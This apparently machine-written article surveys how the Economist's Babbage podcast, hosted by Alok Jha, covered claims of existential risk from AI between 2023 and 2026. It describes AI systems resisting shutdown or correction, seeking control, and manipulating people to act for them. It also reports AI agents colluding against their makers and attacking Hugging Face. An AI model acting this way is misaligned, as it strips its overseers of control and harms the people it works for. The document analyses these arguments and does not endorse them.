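# Alok Jha and The Economist's Babbage podcast on existential risk from AI

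## Alok Jha, Babbage and the claim that AI could end humanity

Alok Jha is the science and technology editor of The Economist, a British weekly, and the usual host of Babbage, its science and technology podcast, which is named after the 19th-century computing pioneer Charles Babbage. Since 2023 the podcast has often covered artificial intelligence (AI), and several episodes have discussed the claim that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Jha's guests have included supporters and sceptics of that claim, as well as people who preferred to discuss other topics.

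In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers voiced the worry that AI could end humanity. It reached a much wider public in the spring of 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that an open letter that spring called for laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and that hundreds of prominent people then signed a one-sentence warning about extinction.

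### From the newsroom to the podcast

Jha spent more than a decade covering daily science news for The Guardian and the broadcaster ITN, according to *Alok Jha*, his SXSW London festival biography. He has a physics degree and also presented a weekly science podcast at The Guardian.

Jha wrote about the end of the world long before he broadcast about it. *The Doomsday Handbook* (Jha, 2011) explained fifty ways it might happen. Its "Tech" section included a chapter called "Artificial Superintelligence", a term for AI far more capable than people, beside chapters on cyberwar, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Jha was therefore treating AI as a possible cause of doom eleven years before ChatGPT. But the chapter is weak evidence of how likely he thought it was. Fifty scenarios in 272 pages leave about five pages for each, and the publisher advertised the book as "accessible and entertaining",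 promoting scenarios such as death by euphoria and galactic collision.

Before Jha, Kenneth Cukier, another Economist editor, hosted Babbage for about a decade, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier*. Jha took over in late August 2022, having already hosted occasional episodes, including The Economist's *Artificial intelligence enters its industrial age* (2022) that June. Cukier was still hosting on August 16th for The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* Two weeks later Jha hosted The Economist's *The open-source intelligence war* (2022), and by October 21st The Economist was naming him as host in the programme's standard description. Colleagues still stand in for him, including Cukier in August 2024 and Alex Hern, The Economist's AI writer, in the summer of 2026.

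In The Economist's *How science can save the world*, from September 2022, the astronomer Martin Rees, one of Jha's first guests as regular host, discussed the three "mega-catastrophes" that worried him most. The programme was therefore covering large-scale dangers before the AI warnings of 2023. Jha became science and technology editor later, at almost exactly the time that extinction became a mainstream AI story. The episode descriptions collected in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of alok jha* give that title to Geoff Carr on March 29th 2023 and to Jha a week later.

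### One guest or several

Babbage episodes are usually either long interviews with a single guest or reported pieces with several contributors, and both tend to last between 35 and 45 minutes. In an older blurb, the host "talks to our correspondents"; more recently, The Economist has advertised "in-depth interviews with top scientists" alongside special episodes.

An episode's format affects its balance. In April 2025 the anthropologist Herman Pontzer was the only guest on an episode in which he argued that people who exercise to lose weight are probably wasting their time. That claim is contested, and only Jha was there to object. A well-prepared host will put the other side's arguments, but he cannot match a specialist on the specialist's own data, and he has to leave the guest time to talk. The same holds for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who appeared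 alone in The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton* to argue that these networks can think, reason and understand.

The balance of a podcast's interviews depends on the run of episodes. A sceptic interviewed in November can answer an enthusiast interviewed in September, but only if the listener hears both episodes.

A reported episode can include people who disagree with each other. When Babbage examined deep-sea mining in July 2023, the head of a mining company made his case and two oceanographers explained what worried them about the lack of evidence on its effects. A correspondent can record such contributors in different places, and the producers then create much of the argument by setting one claim against another in the edit. However, five or six speakers in 43 minutes get at most seven or eight minutes each, which is enough for an objection but rather short for an argument with several steps.

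A longer guest list does not guarantee a wider range of opinion either. In 2026 the programme devoted an episode to "world models", AI systems meant to model physical reality better than chatbots do. All three outside guests worked at companies developing AI. They could correct one another on engineering, but none was an obvious choice to argue that the whole enterprise was dangerous. Some episodes fall between the two forms, pairing one prominent outsider with an Economist correspondent who can offer a second opinion.

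### The argument for existential risk

Many books have argued that AI could end humanity. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, traces the argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, through Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The versions differ, but most have three steps.

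The argument begins with the premise that AI systems may come to outdo people at science, engineering, planning and persuasion, the work on which human power rests. This may happen quickly, because a system that is good at AI research could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The Economist, introducing a 2026 episode with Tegmark, said it could lead to a superintelligence "beyond human understanding, and possibly beyond human control".

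Engineers do not write out a modern AI system's goals. They train it, adjusting a vast number of internal values until its behaviour scores well, and they get whatever tendencies happened to earn that score. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, contrasts things that are "grown" with things that are "crafted". Training is often compared to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. Similarly, a system could perform well throughout its training and then pursue something its makers never intended once its circumstances changed. Making a system's goals match those of people is called the alignment problem.

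The last step in the argument is that people may be unable to correct such a system. When they find a fault in an ordinary machine, they switch it off and repair it. But a system that can plan will usually achieve less of what it aims at if somebody switches it off or rewrites its aims, so almost any aim gives it a reason to prevent both. If it is also more capable than its operators, it may succeed. An error in its goals then becomes permanent, and people could die because they obstruct the system or because it takes the resources they live on. None of this requires malice or consciousness, so whether a chatbot is sentient, which Cukier's episode explored in 2022, is a separate question.

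Each step contains a "may", and the conclusion needs every step to hold. Someone who gave each step even odds, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of the conclusion at one in eight, which is far from certain but still horrifying. Lawfare's reviewer considered Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question deserves more attention than it usually gets. Weaker systems might cause enough trouble to frighten governments into acting, or help researchers solve alignment, but they might also speed up the race.

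### Other dangers, and two kinds of doubt

The three steps describe loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against the wishes of those who built or run it. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example to make weapons or attack computers, and the system may do exactly what its user asks. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, came on Babbage in September 2023 to discuss technologies whose dangers included weaponised synthetic substances. Near-term harms are those AI already causes or could soon cause, such as disinformation, bias and lost jobs.

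These labels overlap, since misuse and loss of control describe causes and "near-term" describes timing. A faked video released before next month's election is both misuse and a near-term harm. Loss of control can also be near-term, and it can stop well short of disaster. For example, in July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models colluded against their makers and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Economist's *Anatomy of an AI attack*. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills or harms people on a very large scale without ending humanity. Either misuse or loss of control could cause such a disaster.

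Misuse of AI should be taken as seriously as loss of control. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger lies in the power that superintelligence would give and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. If he is right, a podcast guest who rebuts the rogue machine scenario has answered only part of the case for existential risk.

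People resist the argument for different reasons. Some doubt that AI systems have the abilities that the gravest warnings presuppose. Gary Marcus, an expert on human and machine intelligence, took this view on the programme in March 2023, when he suggested that GPT-4, OpenAI's new large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language), would not matter very much in the history of machine intelligence. Others think present harms deserve attention before extinction, however able AI becomes. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li came close to this view that November, when she urged a focus on disinformation, bias and disruption to jobs.

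Better AI models are direct evidence against doubts about capability. They are much weaker evidence against doubts about priority, which are judgements about where attention should go, and more capable models may well make present harms worse. Doubts about capability are not always reassuring, either. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu suggests that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, but he still thinks it obvious that current models do things at odds with human objectives.

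### Whose opinion is whose

The Economist began charging for most of its podcasts in autumn 2023, and full episodes and transcripts are now largely limited to subscribers. The short description published with each episode is free and names the host, the guests and the question. These descriptions are good evidence of whom the programme invited and how it framed the subject, but poor evidence of how hard Jha pressed his guests or what they conceded.

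They also mix guests' opinions, interviewers' questions and The Economist's own prose. A guest's opinion normally appears under the guest's name. A question does not show what the interviewer believes, since someone who asks whether the world is ready for an "intelligence explosion" may think the idea urgent or absurd. The rest of the text is The Economist's, and it is not always neutral. The text for Li's episode, for instance, contrasted fears of existential risk with her "more nuanced approach", without attributing that judgment to anyone.

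The Economist also publishes its leaders, the articles that state its editorial position, unsigned, so they cannot be read as Jha's opinions even when they concern the science he edits. He has even less connection to its other podcasts. He did not take part in *The end of the world is AI?*, a September 2026 episode of its daily programme The Intelligence, in which other presenters discussed whether AI was becoming uncontrollably powerful.

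Jha has made very few signed or spoken statements about the size of the risk. In the appearances collected by ivy.fm, on subjects from bird flu to Antarctic volcanoes, he hosts or asks the questions, and no description credits him with a view on the dangers of AI. His predecessor, Cukier, was less guarded and argued on another podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks, may be impossible. Jha's nearest equivalent is his 2011 chapter on superintelligence, in a book meant to entertain.

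## The warnings of spring 2023 and the programme's first response

### Gary Marcus on GPT-4

Jha's episode on GPT-4, *Is GPT-4 the dawn of true artificial intelligence?*, came out on March 22nd 2023, when ChatGPT already had over 100m monthly users. It was mostly about the model's abilities. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, discussed how such models work. Ludwig Siegele of The Economist helped put GPT-4 through something like a Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The episode's description listed the model's strengths but also noted that it made up answers and had no information about events after September 2021. Marcus thought the model meant rather little for AGI.

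The description gives his verdict without his reasons, but he was making the same case elsewhere. In GZERO Media's *Is ChatGPT all it's cracked up to be?* he called these systems "autocomplete on steroids", and the programme's summary noted their trouble with the concept of truth. A model trained to continue text plausibly has no separate mechanism for checking whether the continuation is true. *A Skeptical Take on the AI Revolution* (Klein and Marcus, 2023) discussed why more data would not fix such limits. That view challenged the industry's main strategy of making the same kind of system bigger.

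Marcus also complained about secrecy. In a post on GPT-4, he objected that outsiders had no idea what was in its training data. They could not anticipate which problems it would solve and which it would fail, so they were badly placed to predict its effects on society.

Marcus doubted the technology but still worried about the harm it could do. His interview with Klein also covered misinformation at scale, a worry that follows from his low opinion of the technology, because a machine that writes fluently with no grip on truth is well suited to propaganda. Later progress has overtaken his doubt that GPT-4 and similar models would matter much to machine intelligence, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That progress does not affect the complaint about secrecy, which never depended on the models being weak.

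### Jobs, risk and regulation in April

A month later the programme addressed the worry directly in *How worrying is generative AI?*, with Kenneth Cukier again as host. His Economist colleagues Abby Bertics and Arjun Ramani explained how large language models work, what risk they pose and what to do about it. Callum Williams, a senior economics writer, considered how AI might disrupt workplaces, and Tom Standage, the deputy editor, asked how governments could regulate it without hindering innovation. The episode's description named no outside guest, so no researcher, frightened or dismissive, challenged the staff's views.

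The episode followed a leader of April 20th on how to worry wisely about AI, the theme of that week's issue. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a technology blogger, the issue's lead article said that rapid progress was causing both fear and excitement, and asked how worried readers should be. The podcast asked its listeners nearly the same question.

The podcast's description began with the unease of "content-creators and white-collar professionals" whose jobs seemed to be at risk. It added that automation was not new, but that the speed, visibility and hype made this round seem alarming. The lead article began instead with the engineers, who were surprised by the talents their models developed as they grew. This is the more troubling opening, because economists have long experience of machines displacing workers, but if builders cannot foresee what the next model will be able to do,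 they cannot easily promise that it will be safe. The podcast's description also implied that regulation might reduce innovation. The article likewise set the hopes of AI's proponents, such as new drugs and materials, beside the fears.

Cukier's own opinion was much firmer than either text. According to Chace's *Kenn Cukier*, an account of a podcast conversation with him, Cukier doubted that AGI was possible, called the idea "crazy" and thought it undesirable. Chace admired The Economist's coverage of AI but complained that it rarely looked more than about five years ahead. Cukier replied that superintelligence and the end of most paid work were probably fifty years off, and that newspapers had not generally looked that far ahead. A five-year horizon suits a discussion of jobs much better than one of extinction, which most of those who fear it expected to come later. However, none of this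 shows that Cukier slanted the April episode.

### Hinton leaves Google

On May 1st The New York Times published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton explained why he was leaving Google. He had worked there since 2013, when it bought his company for $44m. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His age, 75, was another reason. He called Google a "proper steward" of the technology and said that it had acted responsibly, and he was not leaving in protest against the company.

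Prakash reports mainly Hinton's fears about misuse and near-term harms. Hinton expected a flood of fake text and images that would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. He thought AI would take over drudge work and perhaps much else, and he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from using it. He had not signed the March open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, but he did not want companies to scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

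Two days later, at a technology conference, he talked much more about loss of control. Brown describes Hinton's argument in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Digital systems have an advantage over brains because many copies of one model can run on different machines, and whatever one copy learns, the others can have at once. A person who has mastered quantum mechanics must teach it to the next person slowly and painfully. Hinton then supposed that somebody would let such systems set their own subgoals, or intermediate aims that help towards a larger one, and that they would soon settle on getting more control.

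He did not think that confining the system to a computer would help much. A model that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be good at manipulating people, and could get them to act on its behalf. At worst, humanity might be "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

Hinton had no remedy. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that competition between companies, and between America and China, made it unlikely. That explains how he could fear the technology and still think Google had done nothing wrong. His one hopeful remark was that an AI takeover would be bad for everybody, which ought to make cooperation possible. He later spoke further with Jha on Babbage.

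On the day of that conference The Intelligence, The Economist's daily podcast, discussed whether experts are the best judges of their own field. Hinton's point about copies sharing what they learn came from knowing how the systems work, and an outsider would probably have missed it. Yet he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. By March 2023 he was saying 20 years or less. By his own account, then, one of the best-informed people in the field had underestimated its pace.

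Much of the argument also lies outside Hinton's expertise. Whether a system that sought control would get it depends on armies, markets, governments and the internet's defences, and a career spent on neural networks does not specially prepare someone to judge those. Insiders also have interests, which may lead an employee to play down a danger or a founder to exaggerate the power of his product. Resigning freed Hinton from an employee's pressure to play down danger, but it did not make him better at forecasting.

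### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its statement on May 30th. In it, the center said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be as high a global priority as reducing other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, counted 350 signatories.

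Hinton signed the statement, as did Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta had signed.

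The statement was only 22 words long because, as the Columbia Journalism Review explained, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, thought that a menu of 30 possible interventions would dilute the message. This brevity helped to bring together a broad coalition, but it also meant that a signature revealed little about what the signatory believed. The statement included no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so somebody who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it as honestly as somebody who put it at one in two.

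Bruce Schneier, a security expert, regretted signing the statement. Two days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, mainly because AI and robots act on the physical world, but he expected people to see new security risks coming long before they arrived.

Critics objected that the statement distracted from present harms. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused the industry of pointing at a monster to draw attention away from data theft, wasteful energy use, bias and the pollution of public information. Others added, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, that talk of extinction flattered the companies by making them look both all-powerful and responsible. The AI Now Institute's *The AI apocalypse* presents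 a debate on the same question, with speakers including Bengio and the institute's director, Sarah Myers West. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI a week after the statement, made a different complaint. Its author respected many of the signatories but did not find the danger realistic, and wanted to discuss risks that were.

In the centre's press release, Hendrycks had already replied to the charge of distraction. He listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that society had to address, and said it should also confront the threat to human existence. He pointed out that few people had pandemics in mind before covid-19, and said it was not too early to build institutions for the next surprise.

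Bender's charge is about motives, but a company can have bad motives for saying something true. The charge also fits some signatories much better than others. Altman had a product to sell, but Hinton had just quit his job, and a professor of pandemics gains little from making chatbots sound powerful. The worry about attention is harder to answer, because legislators have limited time and may not deal with both sets of risks even though they could.

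A year earlier, John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had given the best argument for putting existential dangers first. Discussing his magazine's priorities, he said that if people neglect those dangers, "there won't be a civilization" in which to settle the other issues. This argument holds only if the danger is likely enough to deserve the attention, and Mecklin acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether machine superintelligence would ever arrive. He thought the warnings about AI would be useful if they led governments to start managing the technology.

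No Babbage episode seems to have answered the statement directly.

### Vint Cerf's case for regulating uses

The programme returned to regulation on July 5th, when Jha interviewed Vint Cerf. Almost 50 years earlier, Cerf and Bob Kahn had designed TCP/IP, the rules computers on the internet still use to send and receive data. In The Economist's *Vint Cerf on how to wisely regulate AI*, Jha asked him what lessons the internet's history offered for dealing with generative AI. Cerf argued that governments could regulate large language models without stifling innovation if they based the rules on specific applications.

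This approach is appealing because the same model might suggest a recipe, rank job applicants or advise a patient about a dose. Bad advice about a dose can kill, so a single rule for the model would be either too lax for medical advice or too strict for recipes. Rules for each use can match the risks, and regulators who already know medicine, banking or employment can help apply them.

Cerf's approach suits near-term harms best. If a hiring tool is biased, an employer chose it and applicants can complain. The approach works less well against misuse, because a criminal who wants help attacking a computer network will not register his application with anyone. It would help very little if the danger lies in the model itself. If Hinton was right that a capable system would seek control as a step towards other aims, every product built on that system would inherit the tendency. Trouble could even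 start while the developer was still training or testing the model, before any product existed.

The boldest proposals that spring concerned this earlier stage. The March letter asked laboratories to stop training, and Hinton wanted them to understand how to control their models before scaling them up. A regulator with authority only over applications could not require either. The secrecy about training data that Marcus complained of is also a problem for Cerf, since officials can hardly judge a medical chatbot if nobody outside the company can anticipate where the underlying model will fail.

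Cerf was a vice-president of Google, which had an obvious interest in light rules for models. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but Hinton had left the same company two months before and wanted much more caution. The two positions differ mostly on a factual question, whether models are dangerous in themselves. Rules on building models would burden every harmless use for no benefit if they are not, but rules on applications would come too late if they are.

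### Experts against superforecasters

On July 12th The Intelligence discussed an attempt to estimate the danger numerically. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes 169 participants, made up of 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament awarded prizes for good written explanations.

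The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

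| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Those who doubted it argued that millions of people live in remote places, that killing them would take a lot of resources and serve no purpose, and that humans would fight back. The other side argued that an AI could improve itself and resist being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

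Even the lower figure was about five times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction through nuclear war. When the organisers asked how to divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, and even people who doubted that AI would end humanity thought the problem was neglected.

These figures are uncertain, however, partly because only about 30 AI experts answered the questions. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk. Another reader cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction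 risk about a million times lower. The question's format probably affects practised forecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

Four months of argument hardly moved either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing clues about the future. They find it less puzzling if the participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

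In April and May 2023, as the public warnings were appearing, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for a smaller study that looked more closely at why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

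The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. Asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics gave a median answer of 2450 and the concerned group 2045. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said they would be swayed more by demonstrations, such as evidence that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

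By 2025 there was some evidence on which group had the better judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of 38 short-run questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI performing at gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

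AI specialists predicted the field's progress better than skilled outsiders, though not well. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to a forecaster's views on existential risk, which matters more for the question raised on The Intelligence in May. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI's progress are a reason to distrust their predictions about timing, but weaker evidence against their doubt that a capable AI would kill everyone.

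Superforecasters have since changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. After the 2022 tournament they gave it a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a different panel and used a somewhat different definition. Its superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, most likely around 2047. The survey did not cover extinction, but 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's effect on America over the next 20 years to be good.

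## Interviews with AI's builders and doubters, September 2023 to 2025

### Mustafa Suleyman on containment

Ten weeks after interviewing Vint Cerf, Jha spoke to Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was now running Inflection AI. According to The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman on how to prepare for the age of AI*, he predicted that everyone would soon have an AI assistant to plan and arrange tasks, and he expected AI to speed up research on problems from climate change to famine. The description gave two examples of danger, both involving misuse by "bad actors", who could influence elections with disinformation or turn synthetic substances into weapons.

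Suleyman had just published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, which The Economist named a book of the year. He makes his fuller argument in the book and in other interviews. It centres on containment, which the book's publisher, Penguin, describes as the task of keeping control over powerful technologies. Suleyman thinks inventors soon lose that control. In a passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *From the Page*, he points out that the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Gordon Moore could not have predicted social media or cyberattacks, let alone changed their course.

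A review from NDU Press (2025) lists four features that he thinks make the new technologies hard to contain, all of them strengthened by falling costs. The technologies have many uses, so a ban would stop good ones along with bad. They develop so fast that rules are soon out of date. They allow a few people to do disproportionate damage, and they increasingly act without a person directing each step.

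Suleyman considers a complete halt unworkable and unrestrained progress reckless, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box*. He prefers a set of policies including audits of AI systems and more safety researchers. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he argued that governments should license powerful AI. Futurism's *Canary in the Coalmine* reports that, to prevent engineered pandemics, he would limit access to the AI software, cloud computing and some of the biological materials.

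Limits on materials look the most practical, since a supplier can check who is ordering them, while anybody who has downloaded a model can copy it. But catching a small group with cheap tools may require watching many innocent people. Suleyman accepts that overbearing surveillance is also a danger, and looks for a narrow path between it and the misuse it is meant to prevent. He called his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and his penultimate one "Containment Must Be Possible", but containment may be necessary and still not be possible. Reviewers were more convinced by his diagnosis than by his remedies. Mitcham and Fuchs, in a critical review, found the policy proposals the most problematic part of the book, and NDU Press's reviewer thought he relied too heavily on the nation-state.

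In 80,000 Hours' *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, also from September 2023, Suleyman did not expect AI that pursued its own agenda to be an issue for the next few years, but thought it would be a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years. That timeline now looks too long, because AI agents attacked Hugging Face less than three years later, although the harm was nowhere near catastrophic.

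### Fei-Fei Li and the dispute over priorities

On November 22nd 2023 Jha interviewed Fei-Fei Li, who had helped to make modern AI possible. Her research group built ImageNet, a huge database of pictures that computer scientists used to train algorithms to recognise objects. She was also the founding co-director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence.

Li's human-centred approach, as described in The Economist's *Fei-Fei Li on how to really think about the future of AI* (2023), treats AI as a tool that should enhance people, not replace them. In design, this favours, for example, using an image-recognition system to help a hospital's radiologist find tumours over using it to do without the radiologist. The approach also keeps responsibility with the people who build and use the tool.

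She wanted attention to go to disinformation, bias and disruption to jobs. There is a good case for that order. These harms already have victims, so researchers can measure them and test remedies, which they can't do with a policy against extinction. Early decisions about hiring software or automated news may also be hard to reverse once companies depend on these systems.

The Economist introduced Li by writing that fears of existential risk had "dominated the global conversation" since ChatGPT, though they had not dominated AI research. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio, who was by then warning about extinction himself, guessed that autumn that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to the question had risen from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. The piece also cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in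 which the median respondent put the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe at 5% or more. Many researchers seem to have thought the danger was real without spending much time on it.

Bengio had worked for years on the immediate harms of AI, and he did not think people had to choose between addressing those and addressing existential risk. He wanted governments to register large models and withdraw the registration of any that broke safety rules. He argued that this system would cover cyberattacks, disinformation and human rights abuses as well as loss of control. Dan Hendrycks had likewise called for work on both kinds of risk when he published the extinction statement.

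They are right about some policies. An inspector who tests a model before release can check both whether it helps people attack computers and whether it resists correction. Other work overlaps much less. Auditing a hiring tool for racial bias will not show whether a more capable model would try to avoid being shut down, and retraining displaced workers does not protect anyone from a pandemic. Money and expert staff spent on one aim are not available for the other, so Li's question about priority remains even if governments can pursue both.

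Bengio also rejected the complaint that existential risk is mere speculation. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count, and he thought people had to consider scenarios that had not happened. He compared regulation to an insurance policy. The comparison is fair, but how much regulation is justified depends on how likely the disaster is, and he admitted that he could not simulate the future as climate scientists do.

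Li's approach is weakest where it treats AI as a tool. That is a sensible aim for designers, but calling AI a tool does not answer the argument for loss of control, which is that a sufficiently capable system might stop behaving like one.

### Daniel Dennett's counterfeit people

Jha's last AI guest of 2023 was Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, in an episode of December 27th on human and artificial intelligence. Dennett's views on the danger of AI are clearer in an interview he gave shortly before his death in April 2024. The headline of The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* included the claim that AI "could signal the end of human civilisation". But the usual story of how that would happen bored him. According to The Spectator Australia, he added "Yawn!" after describing thinkers who foresaw a conscious AI taking over the world and enslaving people.

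Dennett was worried about "counterfeit people". He thought evolution had not prepared humans for a digital life in which a caller on Zoom might be talking to a fake Dennett without knowing it, and he wanted new rules and laws. Most people would class deepfakes as a near-term harm, but Dennett thought they could be ruinous, presumably because a society depends on people being able to trust whom they are dealing with. He therefore does not clearly belong to either side of the argument about priorities.

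His yawn answers only one version of the fear, since the argument for loss of control does not depend on consciousness.

### Sam Altman and Satya Nadella at Davos

On January 24th 2024 the programme put the question of existential risk to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whose companies were building and selling the most advanced systems. Jha hosted, but Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, had interviewed them a week earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ludwig Siegele, The Economist's senior editor for AI initiatives, also contributed. The Economist's *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision for a world* lists among the "thorny questions" how to ensure that AI does not pose existential risks to society.

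Altman was calm in the interview, describing progress towards AGI as "surprisingly continuous" (The Economist, 2024). He compared it to the iPhone, which changed little from one model to the next but enormously over the years. He expected the first AGI to cause a "two-week freakout", after which people would go on with their lives. Asked whether he would pull the plug if he sensed danger, he replied that there was no "magic red button", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'*. He said safety depended on many small decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to delay the launch of GPT-4 by seven or eight months.

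He thought regulators should weigh AI's risks against its benefits, as they do with aeroplanes, and that halting progress would be a mistake. Nadella believed that by the time AGI arrived, national governments would have a say in which systems were ready for use.

Gradual progress would help, because engineers could find faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. However, Altman's forecast of a brief freakout is about people's reactions, which are a poor guide to how much danger they are in. The comparison with aeroplanes is also weak for existential risk, because aviation became safe partly through investigators learning from crashes, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

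Less than a year earlier, Altman had written that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024) reported the change, which came two months after OpenAI's board fired him and, within days, reinstated him. By then, most of the directors who had overseen the company's approach to AGI had left the board.

The two men also had a lot of money at stake. Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of OpenAI and had an exclusive licence to its technology. But the licence would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's charter left the board to decide when the company had attained it. Both companies therefore had reason not to want AGI declared soon. Altman told Minton Beddoes that he did not think anyone still agreed on what AGI meant. She pressed him on the charter, saying that the companies' existing relationship would be "kind of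 out the window" once the board declared AGI. He replied that the board would need time to reconsider, and that he hoped to go on selling products.

None of this shows that Altman was insincere. Critics had accused AI companies the previous spring of talking about extinction to advertise their power, and at Davos reassurance suited the companies just as well. If a company can profit from either message, its motives are little help in deciding which is true.

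### Bengio in a history of the technology

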